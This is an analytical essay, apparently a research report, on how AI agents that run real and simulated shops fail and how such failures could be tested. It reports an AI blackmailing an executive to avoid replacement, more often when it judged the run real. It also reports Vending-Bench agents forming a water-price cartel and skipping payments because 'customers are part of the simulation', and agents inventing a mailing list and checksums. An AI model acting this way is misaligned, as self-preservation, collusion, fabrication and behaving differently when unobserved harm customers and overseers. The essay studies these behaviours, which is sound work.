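A simulated shop could show this mistake if a simulated user asked for a cube and the agent had to look up the cost itself. The first version of Vending-Bench probably could not, because a formula determined its sales and no customer asked for anything. The agent presumably also knew the wholesaler's price before it set its own. A model could therefore earn good margins in that test and still quote a price to a customer on Slack without checking the cost. Adding the customer's request to the simulation would take almost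 no work.

Real money affects how much a pricing mistake costs. Suppose a cube costs the shop $100 and the agent guesses the price, quoting $125 half the time and $75 the other half. If a simulated user accepts every quote, the shop breaks even on average. Real customers can check prices elsewhere and buy only at $75, so the shop loses $25 on every sale, although the agent's guesses are just as good.

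During phase two, Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars below market value for arbitrage. Gold suits this because anyone can look up its price and resell the bars. A simulated user has no use for a cheap gold bar, but a tester can supply the motive by giving the simulated user the market price and telling it to buy only when the quote is lower.

Nobody was exploiting the agent when it passed up a profit of about $85 by ignoring a $100 offer for Irn-Bru. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus, so it seems to have been poor at noticing what people would pay. A tester could send the Irn-Bru offer to copies of the agent in a simulated shop. If most of them ignored it too, real money would be an unlikely cause of the mistake.

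In phase two, Anthropic added a cost display to the inventory, which helps with cubes already on the shelf. A cube that a customer has just requested has no purchase cost to display, so the rule that made the agent research prices before quoting was probably more important for new products. Payment links also let the agent collect a customer's money before ordering. The merchandise agent even made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and engraved the cubes itself. The money was still real, so real money alone was clearly not enough to cause the losses. But the shop continued to sell its own branded hats very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't sure why.

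A tester could separate the effects of these fixes by sending the same requests for cubes to agents with only the cost display, only the research rule, both or neither.

### When a model says the scenario is real

It is harder to test whether an agent's belief in real consequences matters, because nobody can observe the belief directly. The closest evidence in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* involves an agent about to be replaced, not one handling money. The model plays Alex, which oversees a fictional company's email. It learns from the emails that it will be replaced later that day and that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair.

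Anthropic added a notice telling the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and didn't decide in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of the runs it called evaluations.

The model's belief that a run was real may not have caused this gap. The model decided for itself whether each run was real, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

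The notice itself also seems to have had an effect. Without it, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, even if every undecided run ended in blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models assume their setting is real unless something raises the question. But the rate was also well below 86% in runs the model called real, so raising the question may have made it more cautious whatever it concluded. Asking a model whether its world is real is therefore a poor way to measure its belief.

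Other researchers have manipulated whether models believe they are being tested, with mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies of openly stated awareness. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal activity to raise or lower test awareness and found that the effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed in size and direction from model to model.

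A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To study this, researchers have trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. The hints show which situation the model believes it is in, even when its reasoning doesn't. A tester could similarly train a shopkeeping model, for example to round its prices whenever it believes the money is simulated. But that training might change other behaviour, so the result would apply more to the trained model than to the one running the shop.

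### Models that took a shop for a game

One concern about simulated businesses is that models behave worse when they think the money isn't real. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an account of Andon Labs' test of Claude Fable 5, quotes the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" when planning, according to Claude World. In a version of the test with rival machines, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a competitor ran short of Kit Kats, it raised its price for them by 75%. Radio Royal reports that Andon Labs thought Claude had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and that models can misbehave when they believe this.

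But the simulation also told Claude to do whatever it takes, and that instruction alone could explain the cartel, whether or not Claude believed the setting was real. Andon Labs could test this by keeping the instructions the same and changing how much the world looks like a simulation. One of its co-founders, cited in Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, doubts the comparison with people playing video games, because it is less clear that models reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do.

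The belief that "this isn't real" may go with less blackmail in one test and more cheating in another because it covers two different beliefs. A model may think that nobody will get hurt, or that somebody is checking its conduct. An inbox that contains both a threat and the perfect blackmail material looks like a test of ethics, while a shop with a profit target looks like a game in which the aim is to win.

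Fable 5's refusals give this idea some support. The model lied and colluded, but it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the behaviour than on how much real-world harm it would do. A tester could separate these two factors by telling some agents that the customers are real and others that they are simulated, and telling half of each group that staff review every message.

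Fable 5 was also running Luna's real shop in San Francisco by July. If it applied its reasoning about simulated customers there, real people could lose their refunds. Andon Labs has Luna's logs and could search the reasoning in them for words such as "simulation" and "game", then check whether Luna treated customers differently on the days those words appear.

Agents in the AI Village have mistaken the real world for a simulation. Tekofsky reports that some early-2025 agents thought they were human and planned to attend events in person, while late-2025 agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, as in Gemini 3 Pro's remark about the date. Tekofsky doesn't link this belief to any loss of money, and the agents had raised most of their $2,000 for charity months earlier.

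The Village's data could help show whether the belief affects agents' behaviour. Its organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. They could count how often remarks about a simulation came shortly before those cases and before a random sample of honest reports by the same agents. A higher rate before the fabrications would show only a correlation, but it would justify an experiment.

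### Tests built from real conversations

If agents behave differently in tests, one remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company removes identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a new model write the next reply.

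In one experiment, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The judge's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The experiment measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't establish that the model being tested recognised one.

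In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran tasks from real deployments in an evaluation's scaffold to separate cues in the task that suggest a test from cues in the environment. If the model still suspects a test, the cue is probably in the environment. A tester could send a simulated shop the real Slack messages from Project Vend. If the model still called the shop a simulation, the tester would look for cues elsewhere, such as wholesalers who reply within seconds.

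Real money makes agents harder to test, because a payment changes the world outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model can't act on live systems during a safety test, since it could do the harm that the test is meant to predict. They instead had another model invent the results of tool calls, using the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. When a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. This test used coding work, where a copy of the files reproduces much of the outside world. A simulated shop could look up a product's current price through a read-only connection, but the simulator would have to invent what happened after the agent paid.

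Predictions can be far off even for chats. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search while using its browser as a calculator at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Anthropic warns that simulated deployments never replicate real ones perfectly, and that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

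### What a number does when no money is involved

Models also react to how a prompt describes money, even when no money is at stake. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models in games whose hypothetical payoffs were multiplied by a constant. Cooperation rates changed by up to 64 percentage points, with the largest change in Grok. Models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change occurred at scales so small that no human participant would notice a meaningful difference. In experiments with people, even large increases in real stakes usually have modest effects.

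Wording also affects what an agent does. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), another bank asked an agent on a simulated trading desk to join trades that could hurt clients. Describing the trades in terms of losses instead of gains raised the agent's agreement rate by 15 percentage points, with otherwise identical trading instructions.

Both effects could confuse a comparison between a real shop and a simulated one. Luna's account started with $100,000 and the original Vending-Bench agent's with $500, so any difference between their decisions might come from the size of the number in the prompt. A fair comparison would show both agents the same balance in the same words.

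Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, come closer to testing whether real stakes matter. They asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a 50% chance of a larger one. They varied what the payoff was, who received it, and whether the choice was hypothetical or carried an outside incentive of computing hardware. Many recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated every scenario as a set of numbers and mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Whether the money was real would probably make little difference to such a model.

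Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context. In one task, it chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount it valued the same as the gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time. If an experiment laid out the offers differently for real and simulated money, researchers could mistake the effect of the layout for an effect of the money. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between gambles may not predict what an agent does in a job.

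### Losses that stay lost

The trend towards choosing the highest expected value matters more when nobody can undo a loss. Suppose an agent can repeatedly stake its whole balance on a deal that doubles it 60% of the time and wipes it out otherwise. Each deal has an expected gain of 20%, so an agent that considers only expected value accepts every time. If many agents did this, their average balance after five deals would be about 2.5 times the starting sum, but 92% of them would be bankrupt.

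A test that reports averages can rate an agent highly even if some of its runs end in bankruptcy. The main score of Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs per model, according to Epoch AI, while the owner of a real shop gets one run. Losses can also last within a simulated year, so a tester could reveal this problem without real money by reporting the share of runs that end in bankruptcy next to the average.

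Permanent losses also change how people set up the agent. In Project Vend's second phase and in the newsroom, for example, humans had to approve some or all purchases, while an agent in a simulation can usually spend freely. These approvals may make a real shop lose less money than a simulated one even if its agent's decisions are just as bad. Counting the purchases the agent proposed would give a fairer comparison than counting those that went through.

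Comparisons between simulated and real shops can easily mislead. Futurism compares the newsroom's losses with Claude Opus 4.6's later success in the simulated Vending-Bench 2, and describes the newer model as apparently a major improvement. But the simulation also had no journalists, so the better result may not be due to the model alone.

### Live prices and paper money

Trading seems the easiest place to compare real and simulated money, since a paper account (one with pretend money) can follow the same prices as a real one. But "live" often refers to the data rather than the money, and the findings of two 2025 papers don't isolate the effect of money. *LiveTradeBench* argues that tests on real-time data are more faithful than market simulators, which seldom produce realistic trades. *When Agents Trade* compared four agent designs in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that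 the framework around the model affected results more than the model did.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, ran agents with real and simulated money. In their first system, 3,505 accounts held users' real ETH, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days. The median account lost about half its starting balance, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Their second system, which used mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 and a few real ones, also lost money. Its agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit in a recent four-day window, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

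Comparing the two systems can't show how real money affects agents, because almost everything else differed too. The first traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies and charged 2.3% per trade. The second traded about 100 contracts, let agents borrow to increase their bets, charged less than 0.15%, and ran mostly on a different model.

The second system had real and paper accounts on the same scaffold, which would make a better comparison, but Barton and colleagues deliberately analysed them as a single group. Only six of the 19 users traded with real money, and those six may have set up their agents more carefully. It was also easier to do well in the paper accounts: every trade went through at the displayed price, holding a position cost nothing, and the system closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. An agent that made the same decisions in both kinds of account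 would therefore get better results in the paper one.

Their results do show how much the scaffold can affect agents' behavior even when the money stays the same. The agents saw a leaderboard of the three assets whose prices had risen most, and they bought the third-place asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed. They borrowed about the same amount in calm markets as in volatile ones. When the agents had to work out how far the price could move before they lost their position, they did so in 45% of the trades they opened, but it didn't make their bets smaller. Trades with the calculation ended in forced closure 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for trades without it. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to do the calculation when they were already trading aggressively.

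Barton and colleagues also recorded 416 decision points from production and replayed them with several frontier models. They could test whether believing the money is real changes what a model does by replaying each recording twice, once with a line stating that the account holds real funds and once with a line stating that it is a practice account.

### Varying only the money

No study described here has compared real with simulated money while holding everything else fixed. A real shop changes both the agent's belief about whether the money is real and the customers' incentives, so a full test would vary the two separately. Paid participants could play the customers in a simulated shop, with four versions covering each combination of agent belief and customer incentives.

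| | Customers keep what they gain | Customers gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent told the money is real** | Closest to a real shop | Shows the effect of belief |
| **Agent told the money is simulated** | Shows the effect of customers' motives | Ordinary simulation |

If bad discounts and loss-making sales rise mainly when customers keep their gains, the agent's belief about whether the money is real matters little, and a simulation with greedy enough customers would be a good substitute for the shop. If these failures depend mainly on what the agent is told, the tester should also check whether they become more or less common, since the blackmail and vending studies suggest opposite effects.

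If a test tells agents that the money is real, that should be true, partly because an agent may notice a false claim. Economists who study people also have to limit the cost of using real money, and they often pay out only one decision, chosen at random. A tester could likewise tell the agents that the orders of one in ten shops, chosen at random, will be carried out for real, and then do so. With $1,000 per shop and 75 shops in each version, this would put at most about $8,000 at risk per version instead of $75,000. The agents might still treat a one-in-ten chance as a simulation, so the tester would need to try a higher share in a few runs to see whether they behaved differently.

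## How agents act when outcomes are sparse and late

Weeks can pass before a shop agent sees any sign that it has lost money, and the money stays lost. In the invented airline test, by contrast, a program checks the database as soon as the conversation ends. Suppose a shop agent orders 60 candles that nobody wants. The supplier confirms the order, the card payment clears and the candles arrive on time, so every message the agent receives in the first week suggests success. The only bad sign is a stock count that hardly falls. The agent has to check that count, then decide whether sales are slow because of the candles, the price, the weather or chance.

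### How long a shop needs to learn from its sales

A small shop can learn little from its own sales. Suppose an item costs the shop $8 and sells 10 times a week at $20, for a weekly profit of $120. At $18 the shop makes $10 on each one, so the lower price raises profit only if sales rise above 12 a week. To choose between the prices, the agent has to tell 10 sales a week from 12.

If customers buy independently of each other, weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. At the usual standard of 80% power, the number of weeks needed at each price is about

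(1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 12) / (12 − 10)² ≈ 43.

Trying both prices would take 86 weeks, more than half of the three-year lease on Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna runs. Bigger differences show up much sooner.

| Weekly sales at $20 | Weekly sales at the other price | Weeks needed at each price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 165 |
| 10 | 12 | 43 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 |

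These figures assume steady demand. If weather and holidays also push expected sales up or down by about 20% from week to week, 43 weeks becomes about 62.

An agent that tries each price for one week will often reach the wrong conclusion, because the price with the lower true demand sells more in about 30% of such comparisons. If the agent writes a lesson in its notes each time, it will store many false ones. A human shopkeeper has the same problem, and would probably set the price by looking at what other shops charge. So a tester shouldn't expect an agent to learn about small effects from sales. A fairer test is whether the agent notices large effects, and whether it looks for them.

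Andon Market's agent, Luna, has few sales to learn from. The Observer reported in the spring that Luna put monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, or about nine sales a day assuming an average sale of $25. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day. It probably makes more decisions than sales, so it can rarely trace a sale to a single decision.

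### Opening without staff, and too many candles

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. According to the local news site SFist, Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the lapse closed the shop for three days. The accounts may describe separate lapses, or one may be wrong.

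Late outcomes can't have caused the first mistake, because Luna made it before the shop had any outcomes. They matter more for how long a mistake lasts. When nobody is there to unlock the shop door, a problem appears within hours, and in SFist's account Luna dealt with it the same day.

Over-ordering takes longer to show. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared three weeks after the shop opened, and a Ukrainian summary of the article specifies that Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Stocking more kinds spreads the same few sales over more products, so each product's sales are a weaker signal. Suppose the shop stocks 12 kinds and each sells once a week on average. After three weeks, there is a 46% chance that at least one kind has sold nothing. An agent that dropped every candle with no sales would often drop one that is as good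 as the rest.

People probably judged the candle order by looking at the shelves, since three weeks of sales would hardly have been enough to judge by. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, which is clearly too many even without sales data, and then, according to NDTV, listed them as merchandise. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, over-ordered too, so the cause may be that both agents lacked a good estimate of how small their businesses were. Andon Labs could test this by having copies of Luna place the opening order again and giving half of them the expected number of customers per day. If those copies ordered less than the others, missing information would be a better explanation than missing feedback.

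### Why profit is a poor signal

Luna's instructions measure success by profit, but the shop's profit is a poor measure of how well Luna manages it. The Observer reports that Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300, presumably including $7,500 in rent. Revenue would have to roughly double to cover these costs, which is more than Luna could achieve by ordering candles sensibly. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, relaying *Time*, reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. This supports etailment's account that the shop had about $60,000 left, not that it had lost that amount.

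About $13,000 of the loss had already occurred by late April, so the shop lost roughly $6,500 a month after that, close to the gap between costs and revenue that Luna had estimated in the spring. If the figures are right, Luna's decisions over the summer made little difference to the result. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders of Andon Labs thought unlikely.

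The shop's sales also depend on things unrelated to its stock or prices. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that some customers came because they had heard about the experiment. If Luna had raised its prices during the week of a television report, it could have concluded that customers like higher prices. The shop's lead employee, Felix Johnson, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. That judgement is harsh, but if publicity is part of the purpose, the shop can succeed for its owner while the agent's only measure of success keeps falling.

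### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna's handling of an employee who was often late is the best-documented case of a slow failure at the shop. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* gives the fullest account of the logs. Luna wrote an employee handbook after being asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. The handbook's attendance policy allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and shorter hours or dismissal for further lateness.

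One employee then began arriving late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when nobody else was working. Luna excused each incident. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna said this was no problem and added, "The 10-11 window is always quiet, so we're not missing much." The employee clocked in at 11:08. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. If the late arrivals were spread evenly, the third would have come around the fourth shift.

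Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, since no earlier formal step was on file. The lab then told Luna that it had already had formal conversations with the employee. Luna reviewed the record, concluded that the warnings had not worked and recommended dismissing the employee. It also advised that a human should deliver the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

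Press accounts of the warnings differ. Mint reports that Luna gave none at first, while The Free Press Journal, citing Andon Labs' published logs, reports months of repeated warnings and extra training. Both could be true if the warnings came later. In that case, Luna would have lost track of its own warnings as well as the handbook, because it believed that no formal step was on file. Or lab staff may have held the conversations without Luna. The dates in the logs would show which happened.

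The accounts also differ on which model Luna used. Stan reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model it used at the opening, while Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced by NDTV, names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model behind the dismissal. The model may therefore have changed during the months of leniency.

### Three explanations for the leniency

The simplest explanation is that Luna forgot the policy. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), also relaying *Time*, reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's working memory. Consistent with this explanation, Luna proposed discipline once it had found the handbook.

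But the policy counts only *unexcused* late arrivals, and Luna had excused them all. Even with the handbook in its context window, an agent could have kept telling the employee not to worry while its count stayed at zero. A later incident also suggests that forgetting was not the whole cause. In July, after the dismissal, a worker told Luna they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna, by then on Claude Fable 5, replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the event as "no issue". This is weak evidence at most, because one late arrival would not have earned a warning under the policy and the new model may not have had the handbook in its context window.

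The second explanation is that lateness produced no visible loss. A closed shop records no sales, so every late opening made the hour between 10 and 11 look quieter in the sales data, whether or not customers came. The lateness therefore partly created Luna's reason for not minding it.

The same employee once messaged Luna to say they were leaving in the middle of a shift. Luna's reply began "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn around at once. When the door camera showed an open and empty shop, Luna recorded a significant performance issue. So Luna could be strict with this person when the harm was visible within minutes. The comparison is imperfect, because leaving customers alone in an open shop is also worse than opening it late. A tester could replay the 10:45 message to copies of Luna and show half of them a camera image of two people waiting outside the locked door. If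 the copies that saw the image were much stricter than the others, the missing outcome signal would be part of the cause of Luna's leniency.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, offers a third explanation. According to the Free Press Journal, he thinks the case exposes a persistent weakness in AI agents, which often fail to act without a direct prompt. He also thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. His guess is reasonable but untested, because no human manager ran a comparable shop.

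### Whether agents need a prompt

Some evidence supports Petersson's reading. Luna wrote the handbook only after being asked a question, applied it only after being asked another, and considered dismissal only after the lab reminded it of the record. In August, a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called the AI manager "a damn near non-entity". The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested also rarely used their scheduled wake-ups to pursue a goal.

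Luna did, however, find contractors, arrange rubbish collection and have a security system installed without step-by-step instructions. These jobs follow fairly directly from an instruction to open a shop, and each has an obvious end. But there is no obvious time to dismiss somebody, and waiting another day makes almost no difference.

Luna also received prompts about lateness. When the employee wrote in to say they would be late, Luna answered. But that message was only about whether it was all right to be late that day. Nobody asked whether the employee was always late, and Luna would have had to collect the earlier incidents itself to answer that. Luna may be better described as an agent that responds to the latest message than as one that does nothing until asked.

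According to News Anyway, Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario on seven frontier models and announced that most would have done the same. Luna recommended dismissal after the lab had pointed it to the handbook and described the earlier conversations. The replay shows that other models would also dismiss someone with this record, but not whether they would have spent months excusing the lateness.

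A better replay would start with the employee's first late shift and feed in the recorded messages one day at a time. Replay should work reasonably well here, because the employee's behaviour can't have depended much on Luna's replies until Luna objected. The tester would compare four versions of the scaffold:

- the original;
- one that always shows the handbook;
- one that shows a running count of late arrivals;
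- one that asks every Monday whether any staff matter needs attention.

The measure would be the shift in which the agent first issues a warning. If only the Monday question helped, Petersson's reading would look right. If the count alone were enough, the agent had been willing to act but lacked the total, which a few lines of ordinary code could supply.

One employee at one shop is a very small sample, and Andon Labs itself calls the dismissal "a single event" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Evidence about feedback in general has to come from simulations.

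### Giving agents their results

The most relevant experiment is in ReLiveGym, Jin and colleagues' replay environment. In its Reddit task, agents try to pick posts that will become popular. The score, out of 100, combines the share of an agent's picks that became popular with the share of popular posts it found, and favours early picks. A post's popularity becomes visible within hours, so agents could look back and learn how their picks had done. Yet most agents with the sleep tool kept their initial waking interval.

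Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using the results. In the first, a process adds a summary to the agent's context after each simulated day, listing the agent's past picks, how they turned out, and statistics such as the number of false alarms. In the second, the scaffold starts three copies of the agent at once. Each day it accepts only the picks of the copy with the best record so far, and it drops weak copies on the second and seventh days to save money. The table gives the average scores. (The model GPT-5.6 luna has no connection with the shop's agent.)

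| Model and wake-up method | No feedback | Memory of outcomes | Best of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, sleep tool | 43.3 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.6 luna, watcher program | 38.2 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 luna, fixed schedule | 41.9 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, sleep tool | 23.9 | 37.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, watcher program | 26.3 | 28.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, fixed schedule | 38.7 | 55.2 | 45.7 |

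Memory looks stronger on average than selecting among copies, but less dependable. Selection raised the score in all six rows, while memory raised it in five. Memory gave the higher score of the two in four rows and averaged 43.6 over the table, against 42.1 for selection and 35.4 for no feedback. Jin and colleagues emphasise the consistency of selection and suggest that memory alone may not be enough to redirect an agent that has settled on a poor strategy.

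Neither result is very secure, because each set-up had only three to six runs, and repeated runs typically differed by 5 to 20 points, more than many of the gains. If selection did nothing, all six rows would rise by chance about 1.6% of the time, and at least five would rise 11% of the time. So the evidence that selection helps is fairly good, and the evidence that memory helps is weaker.

Neither method made a consistent difference on a second task, spotting news before a market reacts. Jin and colleagues explain that selection helps when some copies start with a plainly bad plan and the first few days of results expose them, which doesn't happen in this task.

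A shop could easily use the memory method by having the scaffold show Luna last month's orders every Monday, beside what has sold since. Selection is harder to apply. A Reddit post's popularity doesn't depend on which copy picked it, so the scaffold can score all three copies against the same events. Shop customers respond only to the price on the shelf, so three copies of Luna would need three shops. Andon Labs came closer to this in 2025, when it ran seven vending machines, but the copy with the best first week might just be the luckiest. At 10 or 12 sales a week, selecting a winner on the second day would be little better than choosing at random.

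The experiment also did not test the effect of delay. Jin and colleagues varied what the scaffold did with outcomes, but the outcomes became available equally fast in every group's environment. A tester could run the same Reddit task with the same scaffold and hide each post's popularity for an hour, a week or a month, changing nothing else. Randomly altering some of the results would test noise separately from delay.

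### Replayed news and simulated shops

FutureSim, an environment by Goel and colleagues (2026), replays 90 days of news in order, one day at a time, according to Jin and colleagues. Agents revise their forecasts and adapt as events settle the questions, so a forecast may wait weeks for its result. That result is still much clearer than anything a shop gets, because the event either happens or doesn't, and the agent's forecast has no effect on it. But a single settled question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen 30% of the time, so a good forecaster who gives it 70% will often seem wrong.

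FutureSim is a useful base for testing how agents cope with late results. The tester could give half the agents each answer on the day it becomes known and give it to the other half a month later, then compare the two groups' forecasts from the last 30 days. A gap would show how much the delay harms the forecasts of an agent that has no customers, money or shop to manage.

In long business simulations, some decisions have late effects, such as an order of stock that has to last a month. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, which is long enough for a bad order to do damage. But its published scores don't isolate the effect of delay, because every model faces the same delays.

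In a simulated shop, unlike the real one in Cow Hollow, the tester knows the formula that turns a price into sales. They can therefore calculate the best price and how many weeks of data a careful learner would need to find it. If that learner would need 40 weeks, an agent that hasn't found the price after 10 has done nothing wrong. But if the shop sells 10 items a week at one price and 20 at another, the agent should have noticed the difference within 10 weeks.

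### Whether training on quick scores is to blame

A deeper explanation is that developers train models on tasks with immediate scores. In much of today's training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever passed the check. These checks are easy to run when the result is available at once, such as whether code runs. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice at finishing tasks, but perhaps none at checking three weeks later how an order turned out. The benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues criticise also favour tasks with immediate scores.

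The explanation fits Luna and the ReLiveGym agents that kept their first waking interval, but the evidence is circumstantial. Luna's cheerful replies to a late employee could equally come from training to be pleasant in conversation. The scaffold is another possible explanation, since a model does nothing between wake-ups and a message from someone else often wakes it.

Training alone doesn't fully explain the neglected daily digests in ReLiveGym. With the same training, Claude Haiku 4.5 neglected them when the scaffold left the timing to the model and produced nearly perfect ones on a fixed schedule. Training may still be the reason the model needs the schedule. The gains from outcome memory are also evidence against the strongest version of the training explanation, in which models trained on quick scores can't use slow ones. At least in the Reddit task, agents often did better once something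 put the results in front of them, so they seemed to lack the habit of looking for results.

To test the training explanation, researchers could train two copies of one open-weight model in the same simulated shop. One copy would receive a score every simulated day for that day's decisions, and the other a single score for the whole month. Both would then run an unfamiliar task with late results, such as a simulated library that lends books and chases overdue ones. The researchers would count how often each copy checked on an earlier decision without a prompt. Comparing profits alone would not be enough, because a model learns more slowly from one score a month than from thirty, and the copy with monthly scores might check its decisions more often and still run a worse shop.

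## Failures that need several features at once, or none of them

Some failures cannot be traced to a single feature. The AI Village's agents lost days to a contact list that one of them invented, the others accepted, and that stayed in their notes. Several breaches in Agents of Chaos needed an outsider, a full mailbox and access to it. The night-long messages about "eternal transcendence" in Project Vend may have needed none of the six features. Asking how small a set-up would still reproduce each failure helps identify which features it needs.

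### The 93 people who never existed

In May and June 2025, four Village agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 was in charge of finding a venue and had already made up a budget and a phone. It then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a matching name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contents, while several outsiders in the chat repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its inbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the help desk. The search took about a sixth of the agents' 48 hours of work on the goal.

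Inventing the list probably required very little from the open setting. o3 often made up placeholder data, and o4-mini did something similar on its first day. According to the day-by-day log in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which may contain errors, o4-mini joined on day 48 and announced that the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Within ten minutes of its arrival, the Village's director was telling it to stop making things up. Weeks of accumulated notes can't explain this, because o4-mini had only just joined. A single session with one model and a question it can't answer should be enough to reproduce the invention.

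The claim can spread only if there is at least one other agent. None of the six features covers other agents, which a tester can add to a sandbox as easily as to a shop. Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents went along with o3 to be agreeable. But Sonnet's empty file may also have helped, because a file with the right name looks like evidence that a list once existed. o3 also reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. To separate these causes, a tester could send o3's original message to groups of fresh agents and put the empty file in the shared drive of only half the groups. If the groups with the file searched much longer, the file helped convince them.

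Agreement among agents can also spread a false claim without an open setting. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory shared by a group. Researchers showed agents a discussion in which other agents supported a false claim about a checkable fact with persuasive evidence. The agents who saw it later adopted the claim as a memory.

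Memory explains how the list survived from one day to the next. In Kozobarich's description of the Village's 2026 scaffold, each session starts with the agent's notes and the recent chat, and the agent updates its notes after every 40 actions. If the 2025 version worked similarly, the list was in the notes, the chat and the shared drive, so wiping the notes overnight would have left it in the other two.

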